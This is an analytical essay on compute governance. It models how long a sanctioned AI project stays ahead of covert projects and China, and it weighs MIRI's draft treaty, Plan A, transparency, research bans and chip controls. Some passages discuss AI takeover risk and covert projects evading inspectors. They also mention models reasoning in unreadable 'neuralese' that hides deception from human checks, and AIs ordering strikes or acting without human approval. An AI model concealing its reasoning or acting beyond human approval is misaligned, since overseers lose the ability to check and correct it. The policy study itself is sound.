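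Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows, in two years. This assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

One critic found the limit of 16 H100s too strict. The critic took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the size of the largest current training runs and calculated that 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need 1,981 years to complete one. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years, so the critic proposed raising the limit to 64.

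The draft's authors replied that they and the critic disagreed mostly because they had chosen different targets. The authors wanted to prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the critic's figure, and referred the critic to MIRI's reasons for that cap. They also recommended counting 8-bit operations, which would halve the critic's times. Another reader objected that methods had improved far more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. This objection is more serious, because waiting a few years for better methods could make a 1,981-year training run hundreds of times shorter, so nobody would start one before then.

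### A one-year delay from voluntary limits

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a much weaker measure. AI companies would agree to use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, and independent auditors would check their records. In one example, a company that used 64 per cent for this before the change would move most of that compute to serving customers and to safety research.

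Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI automates AI research, by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to prepare a longer agreement.

This one-year figure measures how much the participating companies would slow themselves down. The race would continue during that year, because any company that refused to take part could keep working at full speed and catch up.

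### When should outsiders start training?

The basic formula for T gives the time until outsiders could *begin* a sufficient training run of a fixed length, such as one year. It doesn't include the time the run takes or show how long the run should be. Outsiders could start now and train for a very long time, or wait for better methods and finish the run quickly.

Let R be the number of FLOP that outsiders can perform in a year. If they start after s years, the compute requirement has fallen from C to C/gˢ, and the run takes C/(R × gˢ) years. They therefore finish after:

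**T = s + C/(R × gˢ)**

Waiting is worthwhile as long as each day of delay shortens the run by more than a day. A day of delay shortens a run of L years by L × ln(g) days, so waiting stops helping once L × ln(g) falls to 1. The run that finishes earliest therefore lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about two and a half years if g is 1.5, 11 months if g is 3, and four months if g is 20.

Setting C/(R × gˢ) equal to 1/ln(g) gives the best starting time:

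**s = ln(C × ln(g)/R) / ln(g)**

Adding the length of the run gives the earliest finishing time:

**T = [ln(C × ln(g)/R) + 1] / ln(g)**

If C × ln(g)/R is less than 1, outsiders already have enough compute that they should start immediately, and T is C/R.

Suppose a group has 16 H100s and wants to do a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Its chips perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, so a run that began today would take 500 years. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the group could wait five years and finish the run in two more. It would finish soonest, after 6.7 years, if it waited 5.7 years and trained for 11 months. If it waited seven years, it would finish after 7.2 years.

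The same reasoning reduces the critic's 1,981 years to 7.9 if compute requirements fall threefold a year, and to 19 if they fall 1.5-fold. The group would need 50 years only if requirements fell about 1.14-fold a year. Raising the limit from 16 to 64 chips, as the critic proposed, would shorten the period by only 1.3 years at the threefold rate. MIRI's ban on research matters much more, because if it slowed the rate to 1.2-fold, a group with 16 H100s would need 30 years to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

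### Results for five outsiders

The table applies the formula to five outsiders. The first two try to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The other three have enough chips to do this within days, so the table gives them a hypothetical threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take more or less than that.

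| Outsider | C (FLOP) | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, MIRI's limit | 10²⁶ | 15.6 years | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 H100s, one hidden cluster | 10²⁶ | 3.6 years | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 500,000 H100e, Plan A's secret project | 10²⁹ | 7.1 years | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| China, using a tenth of its chips | 10²⁹ | 7.8 years | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
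| China, using half of its chips | 10²⁹ | 3.8 years | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The two lowest rates are the most relevant for outsiders who make their own discoveries, while rates of 10 to 20 are the most relevant for those who can copy methods and query the best models. A secret project with 500,000 H100e would therefore need about three to seven years if it were cut off from other people's research, and about two years or less if it were not.

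Plan A would publish research and sell access to models, so at first sight the shorter estimate should apply to it. That estimate is far shorter than the eleven years the scenario requires. With a threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula gives eleven years only if compute requirements fall no faster than about 1.2-fold a year. If they fell threefold a year, it would give eleven years only if superintelligence took about 4 × 10³² FLOP with today's methods, or four million times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

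The planners could defend either assumption. They want regulation to suppress better methods. They also let the largest legal training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035, so they evidently consider models of that size safe enough to build under supervision. But if the critic is right that regulation can only halve the pace of progress, a rate of 10 would drop to about 3.2, and the secret project would reach capability equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP after 3.4 years.

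The example of a secret project with 100,000 chips is easier to reconcile with the formula. The project would reach the same threshold after 17 years at a catch-up rate of 1.26, or after 10 years at a rate of 1.58. The planner's rates are already based on the assumptions that a small stock of chips slows research severely and that nobody outside the project supplies better methods.

### If China stays outside

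The Chinese rows use the earlier estimate that China will have 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. An official figure provides a rough check on the estimate of 1.8 million for the end of 2025. According to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), China's industry ministry reported in April that the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations a second. If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, that equals 1.9 million H100s.

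In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might let the American laboratory do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If a Chinese developer could no longer copy American work, and the American pace corresponded to a tenfold catch-up rate, the Chinese rate would be about 3.4-fold. With a tenth of China's chips, the developer would then need three and a half years to reach the hypothetical threshold.

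China could finish sooner by concentrating more of its chips on one project. Using half of them instead of a tenth would save about 1.5 years at a threefold annual rate. Parrack considers that China might be able to pool its compute while American companies could not. A sanctioned project would let American companies pool theirs, but outsiders could still reach a fixed threshold with their own chips.

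The table also assumes that China's stock stays the same. If its usable compute grows by a factor h each year, the best finishing time becomes:

**T = ln(C × ln(g)/R) / [ln(g) + ln(h)] + ln(1 + ln(h)/ln(g)) / ln(h)**

The first part is the waiting time, and the second is the length of the run. China's legal stock of chips grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the chips would need 2.4 years rather than 3.8 if g is 3, and 3.2 years rather than 7.8 if g is 1.5. Such growth would be hard to sustain if the monopoly stopped exports and smuggling. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would increase the stock by about a fifth. If the stock grew by a fifth every year, the developer would need 3.3 years if g is 3 and 5.7 if g is 1.5.

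These long waits do not apply to cyberattacks like those Claude Mythos Preview can carry out. If training such a model takes between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of China's chips could complete the final run in one to just over three weeks. China would still have to find the right methods and data, so the length of the monopoly would depend on how quickly it could do that.

### Which input changes the result most?

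The next table starts from Plan A's secret project, where a threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP and a threefold catch-up rate give 3.5 years, and then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Resulting years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed today (C) | 10²⁷ to 10³¹ FLOP | 0.2 to 7.7 |
| Catch-up rate (g) | 20 to 1.5 | 1.6 to 7.1 |
| Hidden chips | 2.8 million to 200,000 H100e | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Operations each chip performs | Twice to half the assumed number | 2.9 to 4.1 |

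The range for hidden chips is Plan A's 80 per cent interval, applied to a world total of 200 million H100e. The top of the range is fourteen times the bottom, but it still changes the result less than the catch-up rate does. Using the planners' median of 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000 would shorten the estimate by only one year.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the table covers a 10,000-fold range for its compute requirement, C. That range is why C has the widest effect on the estimates. For a capability that already exists, C is much less uncertain, and the catch-up rate matters more. Each tenfold increase in C adds 5.7 years if g is 1.5, but 0.8 years if g is 20. A high threshold therefore provides lasting protection only if methods improve slowly.

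Changing several inputs at once makes the range much wider. The project could finish its run in ten days with 2.8 million H100e and a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would need almost 21 years with 200,000 H100e, a threshold of 10³¹ FLOP and a catch-up rate of 1.5. Governments should therefore not treat 3.5 years as a forecast for superintelligence.

### What the formula leaves out

Outsiders also need chips for research, but the formula assigns all of their compute to one final run. If they spent half of it on experiments, they would finish about eight months later at a catch-up rate of threefold a year, or 1.7 years later at 1.5-fold a year. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments made the catch-up rate fall over time.

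They would also have to guess when to start, since they would not know C or future values of g any better than the sanctioned project does. In the example with 16 H100s and a threefold rate, starting a year too early delays the finish by ten months, while starting a year too late delays it by less than five, so a patient group would do better to err on the side of starting late. If a run failed completely, the group would lose the time spent on it, although it could repeat the work faster with newer methods.

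On the other hand, the formula assumes that outsiders cannot change their methods during a run. The planners' model treats training as a continuous process in which each improvement makes later computing more useful. If outsiders could train like that without starting again, they would finish after:

**T = ln(1 + C × ln(g)/R) / ln(g)**

Plan A's secret project would then need 2.7 years rather than 3.5 at a threefold rate, and 4.9 rather than 7.1 at a 1.5-fold rate. Some improvements require a new model design, so the true time is probably between the two formulas' results.

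Training requires enough memory as well as enough operations. In the discussion of MIRI's limit, a reader pointed out that 16 H100s have too little memory to train a frontier model. The group could move data to slower storage or train a smaller model for longer, but either would reduce efficiency. The estimate in the first row of the table of outsiders is therefore probably too short, unless better methods also make models much smaller.

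The formula also leaves out stolen models and heavier use of existing ones, either of which could end the period sooner.

Inspectors might also find a secret project before it finishes. One critic of Plan A put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 per cent in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, and expected governments to bomb it. If the chance of discovery were the same each year and reached 70 per cent over ten years, a project that finished in 3.5 years would have only about a one in three chance of being found. A faster catch-up rate therefore also gives inspectors less time.

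Finally, a member could openly leave the agreement and use chips that were never hidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft leaves existing chips intact, so a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence quickly. They estimate that rebuilding the necessary infrastructure could take a decade or more if the chips and their supply chain were decommissioned.

The longer Plan A lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be. Davidson writes that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held methods back. If each tenfold increase in compute made an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

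## What can the project do to lengthen its time?

A sanctioned project can influence how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous model falls and how many chips outsiders have, though it cannot change how much compute such a model takes today. It can also use its lead to make some dangerous capabilities less harmful. Most of these choices have drawbacks, and some could make the end of the race-free period much more dangerous.

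### More chips or better methods

A project can improve its models by training them with more compute or by inventing better methods. Unlike data centres, methods leak, and each leaked method lowers the compute outsiders need. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* therefore relies mainly on growth in monitored compute, while regulators hold methods back.

The planners roughly estimate that 67 per cent of progress in methods would reach covert projects if all research were public. Suppose the legal developers improve their models by the equivalent of a 100-fold increase in training compute. If the whole improvement comes from better methods and 67 per cent of it reaches outsiders, the outsiders' compute requirements fall about 22-fold (100 to the power 0.67). Outsiders who were improving their own methods threefold a year would save 2.8 years. If the improvement comes from more chips, they save no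 time unless they steal the finished model.

Extra compute also lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in ordinary language, because people can then check the reasoning for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in numbers nobody could read, which researchers call "neuralese", might be more efficient. The planners would let regulators ban neuralese and have developers make up the lost efficiency with larger models.

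However, compute and methods are hard to separate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, more compute for experiments produces better methods. Regulators would therefore have to hold back research that became easier as the data centres grew.

### What happens if the deal breaks down?

Tom Davidson warns, as part of a broader objection to Plan A, that its collapse in 2040 could bring an intelligence explosion in less than a day. In the Forethought essay, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder that people pile up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

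Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another would.

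A reader of the Forethought essay replied that some steps take time however much compute a project has. If an experiment takes a week, more chips will not shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of less than a day, but an explosion that took several weeks could still be too fast for other governments to stop.

How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an ordinary race would almost certainly end in human extinction, a faster explosion after a deal breaks down adds little risk. If the risk in an ordinary race is only about 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would slow the explosion, Plan A's extra chips could raise it considerably.

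One of the planners sees around a 20 per cent chance that a covert project will overtake the legal ones, or threaten to overtake them, in the first ten years. A colleague thinks the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating in that time.

### Mutual destruction of data centres

The planners propose *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its new AI data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy that country's data centres.

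The planners chose places where the owner could not defend its data centres but could wreck them before leaving. They expect more distant locations to carry a greater risk that the two countries would fight over the sites or that one would hold on to its chips. Both countries would also store a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to what they had before the deal, and would use it if the deal broke down.

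Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A country might take days to notice a violation and respond, and by then the cheater could have copied its models and methods to another site. Most of all, he doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, but this deal depends on a government destroying its rival's data centres even though it expects to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robot industry, or the rival could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, such an exchange could destroy most of both countries' economies.

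China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's scenario, it has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. China would hold 8 per cent of the stored reserves and the United States 80 per cent, so mutual destruction would leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies. One critic of AI Futures Project adds that the proposal has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything, so countries would hesitate to sign it.

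### Davidson's alternative

Davidson would instead start by having governments ban new AI chips and chip factories, while the legal projects advanced slowly through better methods. A breakdown would then leave everyone with much less compute. The policy would also be easier to reverse, since governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres.

The main drawbacks are that methods leak and that models built this way may be harder to oversee. To limit leaks, Davidson proposes tighter security, methods that work only with a great deal of compute, and software designed for chips that outsiders do not have. These measures would protect best against small groups, because a covert programme with hundreds of thousands of chips could also benefit from many of the methods that need large amounts of compute.

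Davidson leans towards this order but is unsure which is safer. The planners' estimates give him some support, because they put a breakdown as more likely than a successful covert project. But their 20 per cent estimate for a covert project succeeding assumes that regulators hold methods back. If the legal projects advanced mainly through methods, a covert project would catch up faster and be more likely to succeed.

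### Openness or secrecy

How fast outsiders catch up also depends on how much research the project publishes. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares three arrangements for projects that keep developing new models.

Under *total research transparency*, the public can see nearly all code and experiments, while model parameters and much of the training data stay secret. To prevent theft, all information leaving a research data centre must pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days to copy, even if nobody else used the connection. Everything sent would also go into a public database.

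Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a secure area and auditors publish edited reports. Many methods would still leak, because researchers go home and remember what they have seen. *Algorithmic security* prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and cutting off their communication with anyone outside.

The table applies the planners' estimates of leakage to a 100-fold gap in compute, assuming that outsiders get all their better methods from the legal projects.

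| Arrangement | Progress in methods that leaks | Years to close the gap if legal methods improve tenfold a year | Years if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 14 | 30 |

The longest periods are too optimistic, because outsiders who improved their methods only 1.5-fold a year on their own would close the gap in about 11 years, even without leaks. Strict secrecy could still gain the project several years.

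The planners nevertheless recommend openness, because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research is secret, governments must rely on advice from the companies they regulate. Publishing it lets academics and rival companies point out mistakes and lets anyone search the records for signs of cheating, although those records would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

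Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, describes how secrecy hampers outside checks today. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to the risk of misaligned AI. For months, only a small group of its staff could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people joined, they raised many points the group had missed.

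Openness may also slow research, because a company has little reason to pay for a new method if its competitors can copy it immediately. If this cut the annual improvement from tenfold to threefold, outsiders would need 6.3 years to close the gap under full openness, compared with 4.3 years under filtered transparency with research continuing at its old pace. But one of the planners has reportedly conceded that openness alone would not slow research enough, so this advantage depends largely on regulation.

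There are also political drawbacks. Planned Obsolescence notes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Companies might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they could no longer keep the results private.

### Banning research

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would use the law to slow the improvement of methods. It would restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to spread training over many sites. For the most dangerous topics, the ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. AI for specific purposes, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

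Let q be the share of progress that the ban prevents, measured on a logarithmic scale. The basic formula then becomes:

**T = ln(C/S) / [(1 − q) × ln(g)]**

If outsiders face a 100-fold gap that shrinks threefold each year, they need 4.2 years to catch up without a ban. A ban that prevents half of the progress doubles this to 8.4 years, one that prevents 80 per cent extends it to 21 years, and one that prevents 90 per cent extends it to 42. The last improvements in enforcement therefore gain the most time, but they are probably also the hardest to achieve.

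Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also offer money and asylum to whistleblowers. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and governments could do the same for AI researchers.

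Inspectors would also check the training runs that the draft still permits. An unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

Small groups would be much harder to stop. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Even if nobody found these groups, a ban would deprive them of funding, colleagues and new papers, which could slow their work.

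The ban would also restrict freedom of inquiry, and Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Courts have not settled whether the US constitution allows this, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. AI research would be harder to restrict because much of the knowledge is already public and officials would have to decide which improvements bring superintelligence closer. An authoritarian government could also use the power to track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

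The commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* wants to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced learning algorithms because he or she expects superhuman AI on modest hardware. The planners oppose surveillance of researchers. They hope the risk will stay low because legal AI research progresses slowly and few chips are held covertly.

A long pause is also less useful if researchers cannot study the kind of AI they will eventually have to control. One planner puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 per cent after ten years of strict compute limits with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are his guesses about his own proposal, but they illustrate why a government might accept a shorter pause in return for better safety research.

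### Fewer chips outside

Removing nine tenths of outsiders' chips gives the project only one more year if the compute needed to catch up falls tenfold a year, but 5.7 more years if it falls 1.5-fold a year. Research restrictions can slow that fall, so they and chip controls reinforce each other.

The project can most directly reduce the stock of chips outside its control by admitting more members. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Under MIRI's draft, countries would have a strong reason to join, because members could buy and use chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden. If necessary, the coalition could also stop non-members from renting chips in member countries.

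The draft would give members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

The coalition could also limit annual production to replacements and a modest expansion. This would leave a departing member with fewer chips and make hidden stocks easier to rule out. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for 97.5 per cent of the world total if it were 20 million H100e, but 99.75 per cent if it were 200 million. Plan A's growth in compute makes this harder unless inspectors track every new chip from the factory.

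Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. But the remaining 1 per cent would be about 530,000 H100e at the end of 2026, slightly more than the secret project has in Plan A's scenario.

### What can inspectors be sure of?

Inspectors are much more likely to find a very large data centre than a cluster of a few hundred chips. At a declared site, they could require slow connections between chips, which make large-scale training impractical with current methods. They would find it harder to establish what a model already running there was being used for. Chips that inspectors could monitor securely and remotely might take two to five years to develop.

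If members suspected a secret site, MIRI's draft would require the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The coalition's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would arouse suspicion. Inspections and intelligence can make a large secret project less likely to survive, but they cannot prove that no hidden cluster exists.

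Home computers do not yet need monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly.

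That protection would weaken as methods improved. If compute requirements fell 100-fold, the same model would take only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of those devices. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research.

### Using the lead for defence

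A project can also gain time by raising the danger threshold. If software makers fix the weaknesses that one generation of models can exploit, attackers need a more capable model to do the same damage. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose.

A leader may be able to keep doing this because its own models also improve as training gets cheaper, which is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. The leader can use these models to detect attacks and repair weaknesses before followers catch up. It can also run many more copies than followers can, which helps even when its models are only slightly better.

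Let d be the factor by which better defences raise the compute that a successful attacker needs each year. The formula becomes:

**T = ln(C/S) / [ln(g) − ln(d)]**

With a 100-fold gap that shrinks threefold each year, defences that double the requirement each year would extend the period from 4.2 years to about 11. If defences raised the requirement at least as fast as outsiders closed the gap, outsiders would never catch up. Nobody has measured how fast defences raise the requirement, and the rate surely differs between kinds of attack.

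In some fields, the attacker has a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model-designed toxic agent for which even a much better model may not find a cure. Scher and colleagues add that defenders may need time to protect critical systems even where they would eventually win. A single successful attack during that time could be catastrophic.

The leader's advantage may also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that diminishing returns to compute will eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that this depends on how one measures capability. They compare a leader and a follower whose effective compute grows at different exponential rates:

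**gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀), with b > a > 1**

P is performance as a function of effective compute C, C₀ is the compute both start with, t is time in years, and b and a are the annual growth factors of the leader and the follower. If performance has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, the leader and the follower both approach it and the gap disappears. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps growing. For measures without a maximum that grow regularly enough, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C).

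The same models can fit both descriptions, as their error rates show. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If a follower makes errors 2 per cent of the time, a leader with 90 times the compute makes them 1 per cent of the time, a difference of one percentage point. When the follower's rate falls to 0.02 per cent, the difference is only 0.01 percentage points, but the leader still makes half as many errors.

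Making half as many errors could remain valuable to a defender that must stop millions of attacks. A lead is less useful against an outsider who needs to complete only one fixed task, such as designing a particular pathogen. The mathematics describes what happens eventually, so we can't use it to work out how many years a useful lead would last.

Some defences also require powers that people may not want to give an AI system. Pilz and colleagues mention access to sensitive computer networks, permission to act without human approval, and monitoring of private messages to detect manipulation. Using the leader's own models for defence adds another danger if they are hard to control. Defences against human attackers also might not stop an outsider's uncontrollable AI.

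For a sanctioned project, the hardest conflict is between defence and caution. Pilz and colleagues warn that leaders who put safety first may lose some of their advantage. A project that paused for five years could keep improving defences with its existing models, but outsiders' models would be catching up with those models.

Governments can reduce this conflict with defences that do not depend on having the best AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological weapon harder to produce even for someone whose model could explain how.
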